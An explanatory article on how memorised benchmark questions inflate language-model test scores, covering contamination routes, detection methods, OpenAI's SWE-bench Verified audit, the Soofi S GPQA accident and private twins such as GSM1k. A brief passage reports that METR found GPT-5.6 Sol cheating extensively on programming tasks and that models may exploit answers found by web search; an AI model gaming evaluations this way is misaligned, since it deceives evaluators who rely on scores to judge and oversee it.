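# Private, self-written benchmarks and the memorisation problem in testing language models

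## How a test score can reflect memory

A private benchmark is a set of test questions for language models that its author does not publish. Outsiders see only the scores and perhaps a few sample questions. Evaluators keep the questions private because developers train language models on text from the public web, which includes published tests. A model trained on the questions may answer them from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on questions that were not in its training data.

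### Training and testing

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. To train one, a developer has it predict each next token in a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model keeps only the adjusted weights, not a copy of the text, but it can still learn to reproduce a passage word for word if the passage appears often enough.

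Most developers describe their training data in a sentence or two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, up to June 2026. More detail is available only for open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data behind every stage of a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly crawled text. The second used 100 billion tokens that the team had picked or generated to improve mathematics, programming and question answering. The model then trained on examples of good answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Test questions can enter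 the training data at any of these points. The team concentrated its cleaning on the second stage and the stage after it, because earlier experiments suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. The model has to work out how many metres someone runs in a week if they run three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the scorer checks for 540. Other benchmarks have the model sort film reviews into positive and negative, or repair a bug in real software. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

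The sprint questions are a sample, and the score on them serves as an estimate of how well the model would answer similar questions. That inference holds only if the model has had no more exposure to the sampled questions than to the others. Similarly, a teacher can't tell from the mark whether a pupil who saw the exam paper the night before knows the subject.

### Contamination, memorisation and generalisation

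Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. Memorisation is answering from stored training text instead of working the problem out. Contamination does not guarantee memorisation. Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that an item can be in the training data without changing the model's behaviour at all. Generalisation is success on items that were not in the training data, and it is what a benchmark score is supposed to measure.

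*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) counts a training passage as memorised if the model, given the first part, continues it exactly. This is a common definition, and a looser one allows small variations. Stoltz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a GSM8K problem that contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model receives only "Jerica is" and supplies the rest, it very probably trained on the benchmark. The check is useful, but it doesn't establish whether a score reflects memory. A model might recite a question and still have to calculate the answer, or it might have memorised the answer without being able to recite the question.

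Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models, of 34 to 344 million weights, on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around a hundred copies, the scores jumped to the ceiling. They fell back to practically nothing when the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and also when it changed the numbers but kept the wording. Models this small cannot do competition mathematics, so their correct answers had to come from memorising the copies.

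A large model can often both recall an answer and work it out, and then it is much harder to tell which it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made of real software bugs. The model had seen the item, but it could apparently also solve it. It derived a fix, built it and tested it, and only then seemed to "recall" the reference solution. Its final answer contained that solution's exact helper functions.

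Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an answer by the model that Anthropic took as a sign of memorisation. The question comes from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. It concerns the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, and the contestant must give the sum of the numerator and denominator of the reduced fraction. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768, but then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. Those two numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct answer (the true fraction reduces to 109/128). Nothing in its working leads to 237. If the model had not made the mistake, it could still have been relying on memory, and no reader would have noticed.

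Some evidence suggests that memorising and solving are also mixed together inside the model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the internal components that a language model used to reproduce memorised wrong labels, and those it used on clean problems it had not trained on. The components for the clean problems appeared to be a subset of those for the memorised labels, as if the model memorised by adding to its ordinary problem-solving process. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research in which memorisation looks like a precondition for generalising well. It is therefore often unclear whether a model memorised or solved a single item. It is better to ask how much the model's exposure to the item changed its chance of getting it right.

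### How test items get into training data

The simplest way for a benchmark to enter training data is for a crawler to pick it up. Leaving out the official download page does little good because people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and other datasets, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues observe in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Each copy has its own address and often its own formatting.

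People also post solutions to test questions, argue about the hard ones and publish the answers various models gave. When Anthropic looked into the AIME case, it found reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers that filters had failed to remove from the training data. One filter dropped any document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token sequences with a test, so it would easily miss a forum post that paraphrases a problem and adds the answer.

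Sometimes a test's answers were public before the test was written, so a model may have seen them in training. SWE-bench draws its bugs from open-source projects whose public history contains the repairs, and OpenAI has raised concerns about memorisation in one version, SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had the same problem with two tests of image understanding. One takes its charts from published research papers. The other shares material with textbooks and homework-help sites, and Anthropic left the score out of its report because so many of the test's images turned up in the training data. Benchmarks built from Wikipedia or Reddit have this problem from the day they are released, since nearly every developer trains on both.

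Some training sets are themselves made from tests. Flan, a popular collection of practice examples, consists of benchmark questions put into templates. In sources of this kind, Ettinger and colleagues found complete test or validation portions of benchmarks, not just stray items. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers want varied practice material and benchmarks contain many well-made questions with answers.

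Test material in training data is harder to spot when it has been reworded. Developers now have models paraphrase existing text or turn it into exercises. The usual filters look for matching strings, so they miss training items that have the same content as a test item in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls these items semantic duplicates. Inexact copies can still help a model. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which masked or otherwise altered test examples raised scores almost as much as clean, closely matching data. A new model can also learn a test indirectly, if its developer trains it on the outputs of an older model that had learned it.

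The last route matters most to anyone with a private test, because the strongest models mostly run on their developers' own servers and an evaluator has to send the questions there. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 partly on data from users who had agreed to that use. Stoltz and colleagues report that OpenAI may train on what ordinary ChatGPT users type unless they opt out, but excludes data from business customers and API users unless they opt in. A careful evaluator can therefore close most of this route, but has to trust the developer to keep to its terms.

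### What a leak does to the score

A little arithmetic shows what all this can do to a result. Suppose a model has seen a share c of a benchmark's items and answers those with accuracy m. On the unseen items its accuracy is a, which is the figure the evaluator wants. The observed score S is

S = cm + (1 − c)a

Suppose a model has seen 20 of the 100 items on a test, so c = 0.2, and gets all 20 right, so m = 1. With an ability of a = 0.6, it gets 48 of the other 80 right. Its published score is then 68%, which is higher than its ability of 60%.

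Subtracting a from both sides gives the size of the error:

S − a = c(m − a)

If a model with a true accuracy of 60% has memorised 20 of a test's 100 items, its score rises by 0.2 × 0.4, or eight points, because it gains only on the memorised items it would otherwise have got wrong. The same leak would add 14 points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 30%, and one point at 95%. A leak that reaches every model therefore raises the weakest models' scores most and makes the models look closer in ability than they are. For example, true accuracies of 30% and 60% become scores of 44% and 68%. A leak that reaches only some models can reverse their order. A model with a true accuracy of 55% that has memorised the 20 items scores 64%, which puts it above a model at 60% that has memorised none.

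Finding test items in the training data does not by itself show that a score is inflated, because the inflation also depends on m − a. If exposure leaves the model no better at the items it has seen, then m = a and the score is sound however large c is. Ettinger and colleagues trained matched versions of their model with and without the contaminated documents. Removing these documents noticeably lowered the score on some benchmarks, but on a set of hard programming problems the model scored close to zero either way. GSM8K had leaked in full, yet the version trained without the contaminated documents did better on it. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the format of the leaked copies and the format of the test.

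The value of m also need not be close to 1. Singh fine-tuned pairs of otherwise matched models on opposite halves of a set of programming tasks, each with four options. The right option depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out, and each training record containing such a fact appeared 32 times. Models that had not seen the fact scored about 25%, which is chance, while those that had seen it scored between 28% and 36%. The exact size of this effect is specific to Singh's artificial set-up and should not be applied to ordinary benchmarks, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will answer every leaked item correctly.

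Let a be the accuracy a model would have on a test without having seen any of the items, c the share of items it has seen, and m its accuracy on those seen items. Its score is then S = a + c(m − a), if the seen and unseen items are equally difficult. An outsider usually knows only S, which is not enough to work out a, c and m. Comparing the seen and unseen items within the same test can mislead, because the items that leaked may also be the easier or more popular ones, so a may differ between the two groups. An evaluator who wants to measure a has to find items the model has not seen, or find some other reason to believe that c(m − a) is small.

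One response to memorisation is to write private tests, such as GSM1k, an unpublished counterpart to GSM8K. Some models did markedly worse on GSM1k than on the original and others hardly worse, according to Discover Magazine's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims*. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing test questions in an encoded form that a model can answer but not learn from. Anthropic holds that memorisation contributes little to its strong models' gains, because Claude Mythos Preview kept its lead over earlier models on SWE-bench after the company removed the items that looked memorised. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that even unseen items may measure only a narrow skill, because a model can get better at one benchmark's kind of question without getting better at much else.

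## The case for writing the questions yourself and keeping them private

People who favour private tests argue that evaluators can rarely rule out that memorisation has substantially raised a model's score on a public test. Developers seldom disclose their training data, their filters miss reworded questions, and outsiders' checks on finished models produce both false alarms and misses. A new, unpublished question doesn't need these checks. The organisers of a session at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, make the strongest version of the argument, that if a model has never seen a benchmark, "contamination becomes impossible by design". They add that AI companies tune their models to known benchmarks and report results selectively. A private test makes at least the tuning much harder, because the company can't read the questions.

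### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. For most released models, only the developer can do this, as Braun notes in *Excess Separability* (2026).

Developers usually search their own training data for test questions by n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The developer indexes every run of, say, 13 words in each test question, then looks up every 13-word run in each training document and drops the document if any run matches. A 20-word question contains eight such runs, starting at words 1 to 8, and all eight include the tenth word. Replacing that word with a synonym therefore hides the question from the filter.

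Real filters vary in the details. The one in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, uses runs of eight, gives rare runs more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short questions. Its developers checked all their training data against 208 benchmarks, and even the part of the data with the highest rate had matches in only 0.026% of documents. This rate is low, but the developers acknowledge that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

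Overlap filters also flag harmless text. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) marks a document as contaminated if it shares even one 13-gram with a benchmark, so its counts are upper limits on literal leakage. *CIDR* (2026) applied a similar rule to 404,720 code files and removed 907. One common way of splitting a list caused 380 of those removals, and most of the removed files seem to have resembled a benchmark solution without being copied from it. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared 12 benchmarks with samples of training text. The three benchmarks with the most matches shared background passages with the training text, not answers.

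A developer can tolerate false alarms like these, which remove a few hundred harmless files. The test questions that filters miss are a bigger problem. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the published filters of several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and ran them on training items that they had identified as semantic duplicates of programming problems. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the duplicates for the CodeForces benchmark and 0.6% for MBPP. Even exact copies can get through. The same team found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in one of Olmo 3's training sets. Olmo 3's developers do filter for test questions, and they have since corrected the error.

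Benchmark writers can make the search easier by marking their files with a canary string, a unique piece of nonsense text that developers can look for. Braun points out that the string has to be added before publication, so it doesn't help with benchmarks already in circulation. People who copy or reword a question also usually leave the string out.

### The rephrased GPQA questions

A case from July 2026 shows how a reworded test can get into training data by accident. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and developers often report scores on a subset called GPQA Diamond. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe the accident in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, their paper on Soofi S, an open German-English model with about 30 billion weights. Many benchmarks have a training portion, which developers may train on, and a test portion,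 which they should keep out of training. The team collected the training portions of 25 benchmarks, had them paraphrased in English and German, and added the paraphrases to the later part of the model's training.

GPQA contains only test questions, but the hosting site Hugging Face labels them "train" by default. The team's software selected material by label, so it included the test questions, and the model trained on reworded versions of them in English and in machine-translated German. The software included three other benchmarks by the same mistake, but the team did not use any of them to evaluate the model.

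During training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond climbed from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Other scores rose too, by 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and by 9.0 on a set of science and mathematics questions. Droste and colleagues conclude that heavily diluted paraphrases inflate scores slowly, in a way that looks just like real improvement. They do not say how much of the 11-point rise on GPQA Diamond came from the paraphrases, and some of it may well have been real.

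The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that Soofi S beat a model of identical design by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, and credited the German training data. People looking through the published training set found the GPQA questions in it only after this report. The Soofi S team withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison and released a corrected dataset. It now checks each benchmark portion against an approved list and screens the final training data for n-gram overlap. The list would have prevented this accident, but the overlap screen probably would not have, since the questions were paraphrases.

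Members of the project told The Decoder that the episode is an argument for open data, because outsiders could find the error only by reading the dataset. That is fair, but most models are not open in this way, so a similar error in one of them could stay hidden permanently. Once the public scores were in doubt, the consortium defended its other results by pointing to a private test. Ellamind, a company in the consortium and so hardly an independent judge of its model, had run a separate evaluation on test data it had deliberately withheld.

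### Questioning the finished model

People without access to a model's training data can look for signs of memorisation in its behaviour. A popular method is to give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it supplies the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this method fails. The tester cuts the question after 40, 60 or 80% of its words, enters the first part as plain text, and has the model continue with the most probable token at each step. The tester then compares the continuation with the real ending. Some testers require an exact match, while others use ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and count 0.75 or higher as a sign of memorisation.

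Some endings, however, are easy to guess. Anand tried seven open models on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. With 80% of the words given, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly. For the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models, the figure was 6.2%. AIME problems often end in a request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete. With 60% or less of the words given, exact matching gave no false alarms, but the ROUGE-L rule still flagged 6.7% of the problems for one model. The length of the missing part matters a great deal. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the ROUGE-L rule flagged Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with eight words or fewer to complete, and on 5.5% of those with 25 or more.

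After Anand discounted the endings that models from other families also guessed, the method still flagged 11.4% of MATH-500 for the Qwen model, against 1.6% or less for models from the other families. But it probably misses a good deal of contamination. Anand cites earlier research in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly from 60% of the words. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained that model further, and the resulting model shows almost no such recall. It may have kept the benefit of having seen the questions and lost only the ability to recite them, though Anand notes that this is not proven. In another experiment that Anand cites, a brief round of reinforcement learning was enough to hide contamination from the detectors.

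Likelihood-based membership tests do not require the model to recite anything. They use the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a text. For a question x with tokens x₁ to x_T, the tester computes the average log-probability

L(x) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The average log-probability of a text's tokens is closer to zero when the model predicts the text well, and a model should predict a text from its training data better than a new one. A variant called Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a new text will contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability. However, simple or conventional questions also get high values, whether or not they were in the training data. The tester therefore needs a comparison set of questions that were not in the training data but are otherwise just like the suspect ones.

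Properly matched sets of seen and unseen texts are hard to find. Braun cites research in which membership tests did barely better than chance on such sets. Other papers report much higher figures, but in several popular evaluations the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, so a program can tell them apart by topic and style without consulting the model.

A single question gives only weak evidence of memorisation, so newer methods pool the evidence across a whole benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood measures to test whether the suspect questions are more familiar to the model than a comparison set. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another model to write the comparison set. CoDeC places a second item from the same benchmark before each item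 and records whether this lowers the probability the model assigns to the original item's text. The added item usually helps if the benchmark is unseen, because it shows the model what to expect, but it adds little if the model has memorised the benchmark and may disrupt recall.

Of 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct, and the rest were wrong or inconclusive. LLM Dataset Inference wrongly reported that the open model OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two benchmarks, perhaps because the comparison questions differed in difficulty or style. It also failed to detect the training portion of a medical exam benchmark in every medical model. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference did poorly because a benchmark contains too little text to train another model to imitate it convincingly. With far more text, its correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

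Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), who developed CoDeC, report much better results in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. In their tests, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, against 75.7% for plain likelihood. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. The two findings are compatible because Zawalski and colleagues compared known training data with different, newer datasets. Zarzecki and colleagues also tested whether CoDeC could tell the training portion of a benchmark from its test portion, and there the scores hardly differed. This second distinction is the one that matters for judging a benchmark result, because developers may legitimately train on the training portion but not on the test portion.

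Translation also defeats these tests. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four open models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and then tested them on the English originals. All four improved, one of them from 57.7% to 69.0%. A likelihood test run on the English questions never identified the exposed ones better than chance. The exposure was deliberately heavy, so the size of the gain is little guide to the effect of ordinary leaks, but the experiment shows that a test can find no contamination even when contamination has raised the score considerably.

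Even if a check correctly finds that a benchmark is not in a model's training data, the next web crawl may pick it up, as *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of evaluation methods, points out.

One statistical test needs no comparison set. It checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, which should not happen if it has never seen the file. Braun notes that the test can't detect questions that reached the model as paraphrases or one at a time. Most other methods require matched questions that the model has not seen, and one way to get them is to commission new ones, as was done for GSM1k. But an evaluator who has paid for new questions hardly needs a membership test, and can test the model on them directly.

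### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known attempt to question models about a benchmark is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers pick 500 of the better problems from SWE-bench. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works.

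OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a web framework. Its hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (versions of Django) and decided to implement it. The parameter does appear in the release notes for version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered it too, so GPT-5.2 had not necessarily memorised the benchmark itself. The effect on the score is the same either way, because the model used information about the solution that the task did not contain.

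The company then had another of its models, GPT-5, probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for signs of contamination on every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, original human-written fix and tests, and had 15 turns to extract details of the task from the other model. It could change the instructions and the question, and write the first words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had come out and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could use what it had learned to adjust its next attempt. Since GPT-5 knew the solution and might have given it away, a second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for hints that revealed too much. OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

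All three models reproduced material from the benchmark. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, including a new condition that makes a login function stop early if the username or password is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted word for word the four altered lines and the programmer's comment above them. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

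This is strong evidence that the models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions, but it does not show how many points memory added to their scores. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks it found strong evidence for, or compare success rates on remembered and other tasks. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but that is not an estimate of the inflation, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details and memory may also have helped it with easier tasks. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training, which goes further than the evidence it published. Another reason it gave up the benchmark was that many of the remaining tasks were faulty.

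OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro for now. The same probing found some contamination in that benchmark, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In the longer run, OpenAI wants the field to invest in "original, privately authored benchmarks" such as GDPval, for which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources.

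### Looking up the answers

Many models can search the web while they work, which gives evaluators a second reason to keep questions private. If a test allows web access, a model may come across the question and its solution in a forum post, a copy of the dataset or, for a SWE-bench task, the project's public history. This raises the model's score even if it never saw the question in training, and a search of its training data would not reveal the problem. Questions newer than the model don't help either once someone has posted the answers. An evaluator can block pages known to contain the answers, but has to keep finding new copies. Cutting off web access doesn't work if the test is meant to measure how well a model does research.

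A model may not leave such answers alone. Frischholz reports in *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a July 2026 article on the German technology site ComputerBase, on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on METR's set of over 100 programming tasks that METR could hardly assess it. This is evidence of cheating in general, not of looking up published solutions, but a model that cheats in other ways may well use a solution it finds in a search.

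### Why the questions have to be both new and unpublished

If a model has seen none of a test's questions, c is zero in the formula S = a + c(m − a), so the score S equals the model's true accuracy, a. To ensure this, the evaluator has to write new questions and keep them private. SWE-bench hid its tests from the models, but its bugs and their repairs had been public for years. Experts wrote the GPQA questions from scratch, but after the questions were put online, a misleading label led to their inclusion in a model's training data.

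Contamination is still possible when evaluators write their own questions and keep them private. The evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and a model can already have been trained on a question that its author believes is new. Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short, basic programming exercises. One of them asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. An evaluator could come up with that exercise independently and keep it private, but most models would already have been trained on it.

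## How a private test is written and matched

A single new question can show only whether a model can answer that question. To find out how much memory has raised a score on a public benchmark, an evaluator needs a private twin of the benchmark, which is a set of unpublished questions that match the public ones in content and difficulty. The public-private gap is a model's score on the public items minus its score on the twin. In the formula S = a + c(m − a), the score on the twin gives a, so the gap gives the inflation, c(m − a). Most of the work of building a twin goes into matching the difficulty, because if the new questions are harder, every model will do worse on them and the evaluator may mistake the difference for memorisation.

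The best-known private counterpart to a public benchmark is GSM1k. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built it in 2024 to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company did this.

### Writing GSM1k

Scale AI hired people in the United States at $20 to $25 an hour. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one of similar difficulty. Writers could not paraphrase the examples or use the same setting twice. The answer had to be a positive whole number that a pupil could reach with pen and paper, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one of the new problems, Lee bought six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the model has to work out the selling price per share.

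The writers were not allowed to use chatbots either, and Scale AI could remove anyone it caught using one. A language model asked for a "new" problem may produce something close to its training data, which could include GSM8K.

To match difficulty, Scale AI counted solution steps. GSM8K's answers mark most calculations with a tag, so a program can estimate how many steps each problem needs. The company then commissioned new problems in the same proportions, and a writer assigned a four-step problem saw three four-step examples. The step count is a rough measure of difficulty because some GSM8K answers lack the tags and a short problem can be harder than a long one.

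Trusted writers reviewed each draft, and then someone else solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this stage, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. About a third of the drafts failed, even though the problems needed only school arithmetic. This suggests that an author working alone should expect a fair number of faulty questions.

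The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, and earlier research had found that models do worse with large numbers even when the problem is otherwise the same. As a last step, the team dropped another 170 problems to bring the two distributions of answer sizes closer together, which left 1,205. Scale AI paid the workers about $180,000 in all, including for the checks described below, or roughly $150 for every problem it kept.

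### Checking the match

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether people could tell the two sets apart. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems saw groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking out the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of a difference, and any difference is small.

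Similar-looking problem sets can differ in difficulty, so the team also had 14 people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people and so few problems each, this can't show that GSM1k is easier, but it gives no sign that GSM1k is harder. Only a harder GSM1k would create a false impression of memorisation, because models would score lower on it even if they hadn't memorised GSM8K.

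The third check used two models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text was older than GSM8K. They could not have memorised the benchmark, so any gap between their scores on GSM8K and GSM1k would have to come from the questions themselves. Both models scored about the same on the two sets. However, the largest GPT-2 model solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and a model that can solve almost nothing will score about the same on two tests even if one is much harder.

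Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, tested 50 published GSM1k samples more strictly. They trained BERT, a small language model, to distinguish the samples from GSM8K problems, and it did slightly but significantly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues later said they had mistakenly printed some samples from a non-final version, so the 50 may not represent the finished set. A difference in style also need not mean a difference in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues say only that the two sets are "highly similar, but not identically distributed".

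### What GSM1k showed

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models. Each question came with five worked examples from GSM8K's training portion, and a program took the last number in each reply as the model's answer. The team then repeated the whole test with a different prompt, whose examples came from another source and used a different answer format. The table gives some of the results, with scores in percent and gaps in percentage points.

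| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

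The largest drop was 8 points, and 11 of the 63 models did better on the new problems than on the old ones. The strongest models of the time had little or no gap between the two sets.

The figures for single models are unreliable. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, probably because the program failed to extract its answers from the first format. Its gap changed from −3.1 to 6.4 points. The pattern within a family of models is more reliable. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, regardless of size.

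The strongest models may have had no gap because their developers were more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models were good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Memorisation also could not have raised the strongest models' scores by much, since a model with a true accuracy of 93% can gain at most seven percentage points from it.

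A model can have a gap and still solve problems it hasn't memorised. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved just over half of the new problems, close to the 54.4% of Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many weights.

To see whether memorisation caused the gaps, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The abstract gives the strength of this link as r² = 0.36, which would mean that one ranking accounts for about 36% of the variation in the other. The analysis, however, gives 0.36 as a plain rank correlation, which would account for only about 13%, and the paper's other statistics fit this lower figure better.

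On either reading, most of the variation remains unexplained. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but did not assign the GSM8K text an especially high probability. It had learned from a second model that graded its solution steps, and that model may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without showing it the questions. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems and they assigned the text a high probability. Developers can also produce a gap without any leak, by collecting training material that resembles the benchmark or by picking whichever version of a model scores best on it. The public-private gap therefore measures every advantage a model has on the public items, not only memorisation.

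### The 13% figure and the release

The figure to use for the largest drop in accuracy on GSM1k is 8 points, from the final version of the GSM1k paper. Some papers, including *Benchmark Inflation*, report drops of as much as 13%, a figure from the first version, of May 2024. That version used 1,250 problems and the testing software's default settings, which cut every answer off after 256 tokens. Zhang and colleagues then noticed that some models were reaching the limit before they had finished their working, so they raised it to 1,000 tokens and tested again. The drop for the small Phi-3 model shrank from almost 10 points to 4 or less. The team also reduced the problem set, so the higher limit may not account for the whole change.

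Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k as soon as three open models of different origins reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. Scale AI seems to have kept the promise. Its *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face was public in February 2026 and held a dataset of over 1,000 rows. One of the files was then 11 months old, which suggests it was uploaded around March 2025, although Scale AI may have opened the page later. The company's *Math* page lists its GSM1k ranking as deprecated from January 2025. Now that GSM1k is public, a new model's score on it is open to the same doubts as a score on GSM8K.

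### Retro-holdouts

Haimes and colleagues set a stricter standard for a match. They call a twin written after the original benchmark a retro-holdout, and accept it only if none of four statistical tests finds a difference between the two sets. They tried this on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about common misconceptions. A typical question is how to get rid of the smell of a skunk, with a bath in tomato juice as one of the options.

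The writers drew TruthfulQA questions at random, without replacement, and for each one wrote a new question on a similar topic with a similar sentence structure. They used no language models. They also studied patterns in the benchmark. Many of its questions begin "What happens if", the United States comes up far more than any other country, and "I have no comment" is nearly always correct when it is an option. A model that has learned these patterns can score well without knowing the facts, so leaving them out of the new test would create a gap between scores on the two tests that has nothing to do with memorising questions.

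The four tests were as follows:

- Older models, from before TruthfulQA, answer both sets and should score about the same. The team gave them example questions and several attempts to lift them off the floor.
- BERT trains on part of both sets and then tries to sort the rest. It got 53.7% right, against 50% for guessing.
- People see two old questions and one new one and pick out the new one. They managed it in 31.3% of 230 attempts, against 33.3% for guessing.
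- A program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares how similar the questions within each set are to one another.

The first draft of a retro-holdout will almost certainly fail testing. The team looked for features that distinguished the new questions from the originals, such as the frequency of certain words, then rewrote the questions and tested them again.

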